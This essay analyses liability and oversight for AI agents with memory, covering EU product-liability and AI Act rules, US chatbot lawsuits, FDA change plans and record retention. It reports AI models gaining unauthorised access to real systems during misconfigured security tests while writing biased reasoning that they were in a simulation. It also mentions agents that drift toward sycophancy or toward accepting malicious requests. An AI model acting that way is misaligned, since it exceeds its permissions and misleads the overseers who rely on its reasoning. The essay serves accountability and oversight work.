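The European Union's 1985 law on defective products let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the defect had probably arisen after the product went on the market. This makes sense for a kettle, which changes after it leaves the factory only through wear or misuse. But an agent with memory can be safe when a clinic buys it and dangerous six months later because of what it has stored, even if nobody has changed its code.

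The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces that law. Like its predecessor, it imposes strict liability, so an injured person does not have to prove negligence. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 added the 9th itself, which the original text had excluded. The 1985 law continues to govern older products.

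Under the European Union's product liability directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. According to the directive's introductory recitals, which explain its provisions, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

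Suppose a clinic in Budapest starts using a new release of Wren in January 2027. In February a patient tells Wren that she is allergic to penicillin. In June a background process condenses the notes about her and leaves out the allergy. In October she asks Wren whether she can take some amoxicillin she has at home, which is a type of penicillin. Wren says yes, and she ends up in hospital.

Wren's supplier might argue that the defect arose in June, long after the sale. The directive still generally allows this defence, but not where the defect comes from software or a connected service within the manufacturer's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a supplier that runs its agent in the cloud will rarely be able to use the defence. The defence remains available for a stateless program that the supplier can no longer update, but such a program is less likely to become dangerous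 after the sale.

The supplier could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company knew, and it covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product. Since at least 2025, researchers have published experiments in which memory made agents less safe. A supplier would therefore struggle to show that the general problem was undiscoverable, though it might have a better case if the failure was of a new kind.

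### Which losses and which companies the directive covers

The directive would not help with either of Wren's earlier mistakes. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property (unless they use it only for work), and the destruction or corruption of data (unless they use it even partly for work). Its recitals exclude privacy infringements and purely financial losses that do not follow from such damage. The patient whose records Wren sent to a stranger would have to rely on data protection law or another claim under national law, and the clinic that paid $6,200 into the wrong account would have to rely on its contracts.

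How a court would classify a memory entry is also uncertain. The recitals treat software as a product but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. A supplier could argue that the entry "no known allergies" is information. The patient could reply that her complaint is about the software, which dropped the allergy and then relied on the incomplete entry. Her argument seems stronger, because the entry caused harm only through the software's use of it.

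Several companies could be liable to her at once. The company that makes the memory software is liable if its component was defective and made Wren defective, and the same applies to the model's developer. She can recover the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then divide it among themselves. The clinic only used the product, so it is not on the European Union's list of liable parties, but she could still sue it for negligence under national law.

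The clinic can also be liable as a manufacturer, for example if it puts its own brand on Wren and presents itself as the maker, or if it substantially modifies Wren outside the supplier's control and then puts the modified system into service. Suppose Wren came without memory and the clinic attached a memory plug-in from another company. According to the recitals, the supplier would not have consented to the addition just by leaving it technically possible.

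An agent's own learning can count as a substantial modification too. The European Union's recitals treat the changed system as newly put on the market when the change happens. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a change qualifies only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also alters or increases the hazard. Wren's loss of one allergy record would hardly qualify, but a two-year drift from booking appointments to giving medical advice might. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

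### When the user's own history made the agent unsafe

Suppose the patient had told Wren in May to stop mentioning her allergy, and the June summary left it out for that reason. The directive allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The European Union gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm.

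Her request looks less blameworthy than that. A court has to judge Wren's safety against reasonably foreseeable use, which includes foreseeable misuse by inattentive or very young people. A patient who is tired of reminders has not clearly asked the agent to forget her allergy even when she asks about penicillin. The supplier would have a better case for reducing its liability if she had repeatedly dismissed explicit warnings and ordered Wren to approve whatever medicine she named.

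Most users do nothing wrong in building up a history with an agent. Months of ordinary conversation can make an agent too ready to agree with its user, as happened with several models that Jain and colleagues tested. In that case, the user has only used the product as its maker intended, while the supplier chose what to store and how much weight the agent would give it.

The outcome is different when what an agent learned from one person leads to somebody else's injury. Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim the same amount even if a third party contributed to the harm. If a man teaches a shared household agent to ignore a faulty gas alarm and his flatmate is hurt, the flatmate can claim in full from the manufacturer, provided that the agent's ability to learn this makes it defective. The manufacturer may then be able to recover part of the money from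 the man under national law. The rule on third parties also protects a victim when a fraudster planted the harmful entry in the agent's memory.

### Proof and national law

The patient in Budapest still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, and if the supplier does not comply, the court must presume that Wren was defective. The recitals to the European Union's law extend this presumption to products that lack legally required logging. If proof remains excessively difficult for technical reasons, she only has to show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. The supplier can rebut each presumption.

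These rules only partly solve the problem of overwritten memory, because the duty to disclose covers evidence that the supplier has, and the February note may no longer exist. Its loss could also hurt the supplier, which would have little evidence to rebut her account of what the note said.

These rules reach patients through national law, because a directive generally does not let one private party sue another until a member state has put it into its own law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to do so. Around August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

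Germany has since modernised its product liability law. Hausding (2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the law that week. The new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

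National versions of the directive differ in ways that matter for agents with memory. According to Reed Smith, Finland does not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden also propose helping claimants with proof at a lower threshold than the directive's "excessive difficulties". Courts may have to decide whether the two countries are free to do this, because the directive mostly forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

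### Stored warnings in the chatbot lawsuits

American plaintiffs rely on state product liability and negligence law. Negligence depends heavily on what a defendant knew or should have known. A company is "on notice" of a danger once it has information that would lead a reasonable company to act. A system that stores months of a user's conversations may hold such information long before anyone is hurt.

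Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) includes claims of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. These are allegations, and a court may reject them.

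Memory has two roles in the Raines' case, the first as part of the alleged design defect. They allege that OpenAI switched memory on by default, and that ChatGPT used what it stored about Adam's beliefs and feelings to keep him engaged and to appear to understand him better than any person could.

Memory is also evidence of what OpenAI knew. In their complaint, Raine and Raine say the stored information included Adam's age and his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline". They say a separate moderation system scored his messages for risk and flagged 377 of them for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. By their account, the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. These scores are a log in the sense used earlier, because they do not suggest that the chatbot read the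 scores back.

In one argument the system remembered too much, and in the other it ignored what it remembered. Both can be true if the product used Adam's history to personalise its replies but not to protect him. The Raines allege roughly this when they say that ChatGPT was programmed to assume innocent intent afresh in each interaction, which would make its safety measures close to stateless even though its conversation was stateful.

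They make a similar criticism of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. They infer from a document OpenAI published about a later model that the company had mainly used single prompts, on which GPT-4o scored 100% for handling requests about self-harm instructions. It scored 73.5% in tests with several turns of conversation. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's statement that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions. If the inference is right, the company relied on a track record from conditions unlike those in which people used the product.

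Parts of the complaint leave room for OpenAI to argue that it did not know Adam was at risk. The Raines say that OpenAI's technology could have analysed whole conversations and would then have revealed a pattern. This is stronger support for the claim that the company should have known of the pattern than for the claim that it did know. They also report that the moderation system gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a self-harm score of 0%. They see this as evidence of how badly the safeguards worked, but OpenAI could cite it as evidence that it had no warning at that moment.

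In its answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Here too, memory could help either side, because a full record would contain the referrals as well as the harmful replies.

Other plaintiffs rely on warnings that came from outside the system. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe brought a case against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled the delusions of a former boyfriend who was stalking her. She says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, which the company acknowledged was "extremely serious and troubling", but that it took no further action (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*). The first claim in Doe's *Complaint* (2026) is negligent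 entrustment, a rule best known from cases about lending a car to someone the lender knows is a dangerous driver.

OpenAI has argued in another case that it had no such warning. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the company also raised a free-speech defence, which the plaintiff disputes. In an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and let most of the claims proceed.

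Several rulings in 2026 concerned procedure. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge ordered twelve California suits against OpenAI to be coordinated and paused until a trial judge was assigned. The motion for coordination described eight of the cases, five involving a death and two involving minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). On 13 April another judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account of Doe's former boyfriend suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

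On the same day, a federal judge refused to pause a case about Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the federal case concerns his suicide, while a state case concerns his mother's death. Both cases involve his use of ChatGPT, but a stored conversation might have given warning of the killing and not the suicide, or the reverse. None of these procedural orders settles whether stored text counts as a company's knowledge.

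### Whether stored text is knowledge

Those who think a company can know what is in stored conversations that no employee has read can point out that the law has long attributed knowledge to organisations, which have no minds. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a US appeals court approved a jury instruction to add together what a bank's employees knew. A company that stores users' conversations, searches them and uses them to make its product more attractive would also struggle to claim that it could not have looked at them. If unread conversations never counted, the company could avoid liability by making sure that nobody read them.

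Those who disagree can answer that the court in the bank case added up what people knew, whereas perhaps no employee ever saw a given user's chats. A warehouse operator, similarly, does not know what is in the boxes it stores. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over automated currency trades, Singapore's highest court considered what the programmer had known, not what the program "knew". That approach suits a fixed program but fits an agent with memory poorly, because the programmer cannot know what the agent will later write to its memory.

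The volume of text also makes warnings hard to recognise. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in serious danger, and a classifier correctly identifies 99.8% of the users in danger and 99.8% of those who are not. Among a million users, it would correctly flag about 100 and wrongly flag about 2,000, so less than 5% of its flags would be correct.

Memory weakens this objection because warnings can accumulate. If a second flag were independent of the first, the chance that the user was in danger would rise from about 5% to 96%. In practice, flags on one user are not independent, since a novelist writing a bleak book could set off the same false alarm every day. Even so, a company can learn much more from a rising series of flags over several months than from one alarming sentence.

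If the law treated companies as knowing everything they store, they could respond by storing less, which would protect privacy but destroy evidence, or by scanning everyone's private conversations and calling the police too readily. It seems more reasonable to ask what the company did with the text. Unread text in a database is weak evidence that the company knew of a danger, though it may show that the company should have looked. A risk score calculated by the company's own software is stronger evidence, and a report that its staff read and answered, as Doe alleges, is stronger still.

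### Employees with a known record

A deployer can also be at fault for keeping an agent in use after it has gone wrong. Negligent supervision of an employee is a closer comparison than vicarious liability, because the fault is the employer's own. The claimant typically has to show that the employer knew or should have known that the employee was unfit, and that this led to the harm. Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was. This rule is hard to apply to AI because it presupposes an employee who has breached a legal duty, and software has no legal duties.

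When a deployer keeps using an agent despite complaints, the deployer's record matters more than the agent's in judging the deployer's liability. If two patients complain in spring that Wren sent them the wrong file, and the clinic changes nothing, a repeat in summer puts the clinic in much the same position as an employer who kept an unreliable receptionist in charge of medical records. Wiping Wren's memory or renaming the agent in between would not change this, because the clinic still has the complaints.

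A clinic may be able to read Wren's memory, but an employer cannot read a receptionist's, so a court could expect more supervision of an agent than of a person. However, Arbel and colleagues point out that checking every decision would defeat the purpose of delegating them. Reasonable supervision might mean regularly checking only the memory entries that can lead to payments or medical advice.

### Animals with a known dangerous tendency

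The common law has a stricter rule for animals. The keeper of a domestic animal who knows or has reason to know that it has a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind is liable for the harm that tendency causes, even if they took every care. People sometimes call this the "one free bite" rule, though earlier snapping or lunging can establish knowledge. The keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, is liable even without any record of earlier trouble. Statutes have replaced or changed these rules in many places, including England and California.

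Applied to AI, the rule would make a deployer strictly liable once it had reason to know that its agent was dangerous. It is hard to decide what corresponds to the animal. If it is the single agent, an accident in Bristol would not put a clinic in Leeds on notice. If it is the model version, one serious accident anywhere could put every well-informed user on notice.

Courts and legislatures have faced a similar choice between judging a dog individually and judging it by its breed. In *Tracey v. Solesky* (2012), Maryland's highest court held that owners of pit bulls could be strictly liable without evidence that the particular dog was dangerous. In 2014, the state legislature replaced that rule with one that applies to all breeds. Opponents of breed-specific rules argue that dogs of the same breed differ too much for one dog's behavior to be evidence about another's.

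Copies of a stateless system with the same configuration do not differ in that way, so the configuration is the better counterpart of the animal. The supplier will usually learn of a problem first, because it receives complaints from all its customers. A clinic would have reason to know only after the supplier warned it or the problem became public.

For an agent with memory, the answer depends on what caused the earlier accident. If the cause was in the weights, every agent running that model version may have the same tendency. If the cause was a note that only the Bristol agent had saved, the accident is mainly evidence about that agent, though the supplier may still learn from it that its software saves such notes too easily. A replay test with and without the note could help identify the cause.

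The comparison is limited because an animal's keeper is usually easy to identify, whereas the clinic, the supplier and the model's developer each control part of Wren. Making companies strictly liable for dangerous tendencies they knew about could also discourage them from looking, unless the law treated them as knowing what a proper test would have found.

### The excuse that the AI acted alone

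Companies have tried to deny responsibility for what their systems do. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him that customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. When the airline refused to pay, Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

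In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal understood the airline to suggest that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The outcome did not depend on the chatbot's memory, because Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the exchange. The decision does not bind other courts, and its importance is mainly historical.

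California has since written a similar principle into statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The law does not by itself make anyone liable. Plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case, and defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

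Memory makes those remaining arguments easier because it gives companies more people to blame. If the patient with the allergy lived in California, the statute would prevent Wren's supplier from blaming Wren's own decision. The supplier could still argue that the memory company dropped the allergy, that the clinic ignored the setting for reviewing notes, or that the patient asked for the change. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen this entry. The patient could answer that losing safety information from summaries was a foreseeable kind of error.

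### Agents without a known owner

An injured person who cannot find the owner may still have someone to claim against under the European Union's directive, because liability starts with the manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative can be liable, or, if there is neither, a company that stored or dispatched the product. If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

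The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes an agent program is therefore not liable for a defect in it, although a company that builds the program into a commercial product can be. The directive also would not have helped Shambaugh, even in Europe, because it does not cover damage to reputation.

The three-year period for suing begins only when the victim knows, or reasonably should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be held liable. The ten-year limit runs even while the victim cannot identify such a company. Where nobody can be held liable or the liable company is insolvent, the directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation funds.

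The table applies these rules to three systems that have injured someone.

| | Stateless tool | Personal agent with memory | Agent whose owner cannot be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom the victim can pursue** | The maker for a defect; the deployer for careless use | The same, plus the makers of defective memory software or other components | The maker and others in the supply chain, if a business supplied the product |
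| **Defect after the sale (EU)** | Usually comes from an update; the maker answers for updates it controls | Can come from learning; the maker usually stays liable while it can update the agent | The same rules apply, but the memory may be unavailable as evidence |
| **User's own contribution (EU)** | Mostly the current input | Can include months of earlier instructions; only the injured person's own fault normally reduces the claim | Hard to establish without the owner's records |
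| **Notice of danger** | Complaints, tests and logs | Also stored conversations and accumulated warnings, whose legal weight is disputed | The model's provider may hold warnings; the owner's knowledge is unknown |
| **Supervision** | A fault in one copy is evidence about every copy with the same configuration | The deployer may also have to check what its own agent has stored | The owner may be at fault, but the victim has nobody to sue for it |
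| **"The AI did it" (California)** | Barred | Barred, but the defendant can blame whoever shaped the memory | Barred for any developer, modifier or user whom the victim can identify |

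## How institutions oversee systems with and without memory

Liability mostly matters after someone has been harmed, but regulators, hospitals and companies also try to prevent harm by deciding which AI systems people may use and what those systems may do. They have long experience with products that leave the factory identical and with employees who change as they learn. A stateless system resembles such a product. An agent with memory also starts out like one, but after a year at a clinic it needs some of the supervision that an employee gets.

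### Approving versions and supervising agents

Governments already oversee cars in two ways. A regulator approves a design once, and the manufacturer can then sell every car built to it. Many countries also inspect each car at intervals, because two identical cars can be in very different condition after five years on the road.

Approving a version of an AI system is like approving a car's design. An assessor tests a fixed configuration, approves it for stated uses and reassesses it when it changes. For a stateless Wren, one assessment covers every clinic and can find common errors before any patient encounters them. It will usually miss rare errors, and it cannot cover what an agent learns later. For example, approval of the model version behind Shao and colleagues' coding agent would have remained valid even as the agent became less likely to refuse malicious requests.

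The institution supervises one agent from its first tasks to its retirement. The clinic might start by having Wren draft replies for the receptionist to check and send. After 500 drafts with few corrections, Wren could answer appointment requests by itself, and later pay bills of up to $200. Every three months, somebody would read the stored notes that can lead to payments and run a fixed set of tests on a copy of the memory. If Wren made an unexplained payment, the clinic could suspend its access to the bank account until somebody had found and corrected the cause, but let it keep answering email. When the clinic retired Wren, it would cancel Wren's credentials, hand over its unfinished tasks and decide how much of its memory to keep.

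This kind of supervision can find a false note or gradual drift in one agent, but it is poor at finding errors that all copies share. If each clinic's Wren leaks a record once every ten years, most clinics will see nothing wrong in a given year, while a supplier with 1,000 clinics could receive about 100 complaints. Graded permissions can also give false confidence, since 500 good drafts are little evidence that an agent will handle payments well.

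| Problem | Approval of a version | Supervision of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Common error in the model** | Tests can find it before release | Each clinic may discover it separately, after harm |
| **Rare error in every copy** | Tests usually miss it | Visible only if somebody pools the clinics' reports |
| **False note in one agent's memory** | Missed, because the note does not exist yet | A review can find it, if records show where it came from |
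| **Gradual drift** | Missed, unless the approval sets limits and requires retesting | Repeated tests can detect it |
| **Replaced model** | Reopens the approval, if the supplier reports the change | Tests may show a difference without explaining it |

The approval for an agent with memory can set limits on how far learning may change its behaviour, and a supervisor can check that each agent stays within those limits. European and American rules for adaptive systems both contain parts of this arrangement.

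### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. For most of the listed purposes, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

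None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, this year's amendment to the Act, postponed them. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons include delays in producing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

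The list includes ranking job applicants but not booking dental appointments. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that turns a general-purpose system into a recruiting tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A clinic that set Wren up to rank applicants could therefore take on a provider's duties. CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers it less clear what happens when staff only ask a general assistant to summarise CVs, or when an agent takes up a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. An agent with memory could take up such a task gradually, first summarising CVs, then saving the manager's comments on them, and eventually sending a ranked list without being asked.

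*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the sale. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It does not mention memory entries, but it would be hard to explain a ranking by Wren from a log that omitted the notes Wren had saved and retrieved.

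Providers must keep the logs under their control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

Six months may be enough for a system whose errors appear at once. But in the earlier invoice example, Wren saved the misleading note in February and paid the wrong account in October. If logs were kept for only six months, the record of that note would have expired in August, before the payment. For a system with memory, a suitable period would be as long as a memory entry can influence the agent, plus enough time for somebody to complain. The Act's wording allows this, but a company that treats the minimum as the norm could comply in most respects and still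 lose the record needed to explain an error.

The Act also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's outputs become inputs to its later decisions. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future ones. Suppose Wren ranks applicants from one college highly, the clinic hires them, and Wren then notes that successful applicants tend to come from that college. The pattern is real, but Wren's own rankings helped produce it.

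### When learning becomes a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using it. For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 43* exempts changes that the provider had already determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out.

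The Act therefore has no general rule on whether a change in memory alone is a modification. If Wren notes that an applicant is free on Tuesdays, nothing relevant has changed. If it learns from the manager's choices to give more weight to experience, the exception may cover the change, provided the supplier described and assessed such learning beforehand. If the same learning makes its rankings much less accurate for older applicants, the system has probably gone beyond what the supplier assessed. If Wren starts evaluating existing staff for promotion, its purpose has changed. CERRE gives a similar example, in which a retailer's personnel department extends a hiring tool to internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis.

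This approach is sensible because it depends on how the memory affects the agent's behaviour. But somebody has to measure that behaviour, and the approach gives providers a reason to describe future learning as broadly as possible. CERRE points out that providers have a strategic choice about the scope of the first assessment. A document stating only that the agent "adapts to user preferences" would cover almost anything. CERRE suggests numerical thresholds where feasible. A supervisor could test, for example, a requirement that accuracy not differ between age groups by more than three percentage points.

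Small changes can also add up. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers. One estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second may then perform worse, because the scores it receives no longer mean what they did when its supplier tested it. This can happen without a substantial modification to either system. Wren's notes could similarly each be too minor to trigger a new assessment but together change how it treats applicants.

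In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on where to draw these lines. The Digital Omnibus also has a grace period that could matter for agents with memory. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change. Two copies of Wren with different memories would presumably be the same type and model. An agent built to an older design could therefore accumulate years of memory without ever falling under the high-risk rules.

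### Change plans for medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for planned changes along with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan for a device that uses AI should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

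Suppose a company sells software that detects tooth decay in X-rays and wants to retrain it every quarter. Its protocol might require each new version to find at least 90% of the decayed teeth in a fixed set of images that the company never uses for training. Under the plan, the company can release an update without another application only if it passes this test. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules, which generally require a new application for a major change to the intended use or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

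The guidance distinguishes changes that a maker applies to every device from local adaptations, which can differ between sites or patients. Memory usually produces local adaptations. A plan could let the X-ray software adjust to the brightness of each clinic's scanner within a tested range. A plan for software that learns from conversations with dentists would be much harder to write, because the FDA expects planned changes to be specific enough for the maker to verify and validate.

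Stored data does not automatically count as a modification here either. Software that keeps last year's X-ray for comparison is doing what the FDA authorised it to do. But if a stored note such as "this dentist prefers fewer warnings" changes how much decay the software reports, the note works more like an adjustment to the device, and the maker would need to have planned for it or consider whether it requires a new application. An agent that only books appointments is outside this system because American law does not treat such administrative software as a medical device.

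The FDA examines the plan before the maker can rely on it, whereas providers under the AI Act assess most listed high-risk systems themselves. In both cases, the regulator or provider sets the limits before the system has learned anything, so someone still has to check individual agents later.

### Identifying the agent under supervision

A supervisor has to identify an agent before suspending it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving identifiers to particular instances, such as a single chat session with the model Claude 3. Others could use the identifier to look up information such as safety certifications and whom to contact about an incident. The paper compares this with aviation, where investigators can identify one Boeing 747 and also find information about other aircraft of the same type.

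Institutions cannot review a year of an agent's work using only identifiers that last for one session. They also need records that connect each session to a lasting agent, its memory and its deployer.

Standards bodies have since concentrated on who allowed an agent to do what. In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for logging in to websites, published a white paper recommending that agents act under visibly delegated authority instead of impersonating their users. With delegation, a bank's log can show that Wren paid a bill on the manager's behalf, whereas with impersonation it shows only the manager. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and authorise their actions. The IETF's Agent Record draft, described earlier, adds a history that others can check.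 These proposals help connect an action to a responsible party, but a supervisor can't use them to find out whether the agent's memory contains a mistake.

### How Anthropic investigated its models' past runs

An institution can keep a detailed record of a run that the model cannot recall. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, an inquiry into four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The tests should have been isolated from the internet but were misconfigured. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. The runs had ended by the time Anthropic investigated, so it had no running agent to question or suspend.

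Anthropic began the inquiry by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and in July it reported three incidents. In August, while assembling records for outside investigators, it found that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which an automated first stage selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity. Anthropic discovered the January incident about seven months after it happened, so a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the transcripts that revealed it.

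The investigators used four methods. They read the models' actions and written reasoning, and they restored runs to an intermediate point and asked the model what it thought was happening. They also edited part of a transcript and reran the model from there, as in the replay tests described earlier, and they looked for signs that the model's internal representations did not match its statements. Anthropic trusts the first two methods most because researchers have more experience with them, but both depend on the model reporting its reasons accurately.

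Relying on the models' written reasoning had already misled Anthropic. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this interpretation after concluding that the models' reasoning was biased. When investigators showed pieces of evidence one at a time to fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5, the copies classed 79% as signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly classed the evidence this way for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic could correct its account because it still had the original transcripts, whereas a log containing only the model's own summary would have preserved the error.

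The findings apply to model versions. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the most worrying because it discounted strong evidence and continued recklessly. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, and was much less likely to proceed when the investigators added signs that this was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real. The fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, had not yet been analysed in the same depth.

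The internal model's good conduct in one run was weak evidence of how that version usually behaves. When the investigators reran it from points in the same transcript, it continued on most attempts, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Newer versions needed their own tests. In a simulated reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these simulated rates to real situations.

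Anthropic was investigating its own products with records it controlled. To allow an outside check, it gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its staff and to transcripts from before and after the incidents, initially for eight weeks. It also published the full Mythos 5 transcript. Because METR can question the company, the arrangement is closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a company report alone would be. Few deployers could repeat such an inquiry, because they rarely have the model's written reasoning.

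### Deletion and evidence

A reset can stop a fault quickly. If a false note in Wren's memory is causing payments to go to the wrong account, erasing the memory will prevent further errors, provided the fault is nowhere else. The reset may also protect patients whose details Wren no longer needs. But it might destroy the only evidence of who caused the loss.

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when an organisation no longer needs it. One exception covers data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. Someone who needs data for a claim can also ask an organisation to keep the data but restrict its use. The patient whose records Wren sent to a stranger might ask the clinic to stop Wren from using anything it had stored about her, but to preserve the entries that explain the leak.

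The clinic can do both if it keeps the evidence separate from Wren's memory. It would copy the relevant entries, their history and the record of what Wren retrieved into a sealed file that Wren cannot read, then remove the entries and any summaries made from them from Wren's memory. It would delete the sealed file once the claim had ended. If the clinic reset Wren before looking for a copy, a court might suspect that it had wanted to destroy evidence. American federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records for a lawsuit it expects. They reserve the most severe measures for parties that meant to deprive the other side of those records.

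A legal duty to preserve records can override a user's choice to delete them, even when the user has no part in the dispute. In May 2025, in the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to delete. The newspaper wanted evidence of whether the system reproduced its articles. OpenAI objected that the order undermined its users' privacy, but a district judge upheld it in June. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, although it still had to keep much of what it had already saved.

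The order did not cover business customers whose contracts provided for no retention, because OpenAI never stored their exchanges. Statelessness protected their privacy better than deletion could, but it would also have left a court with nothing to examine if an exchange had caused harm, unless the customer had kept its own log.

### Memory systems that hide what they should delete

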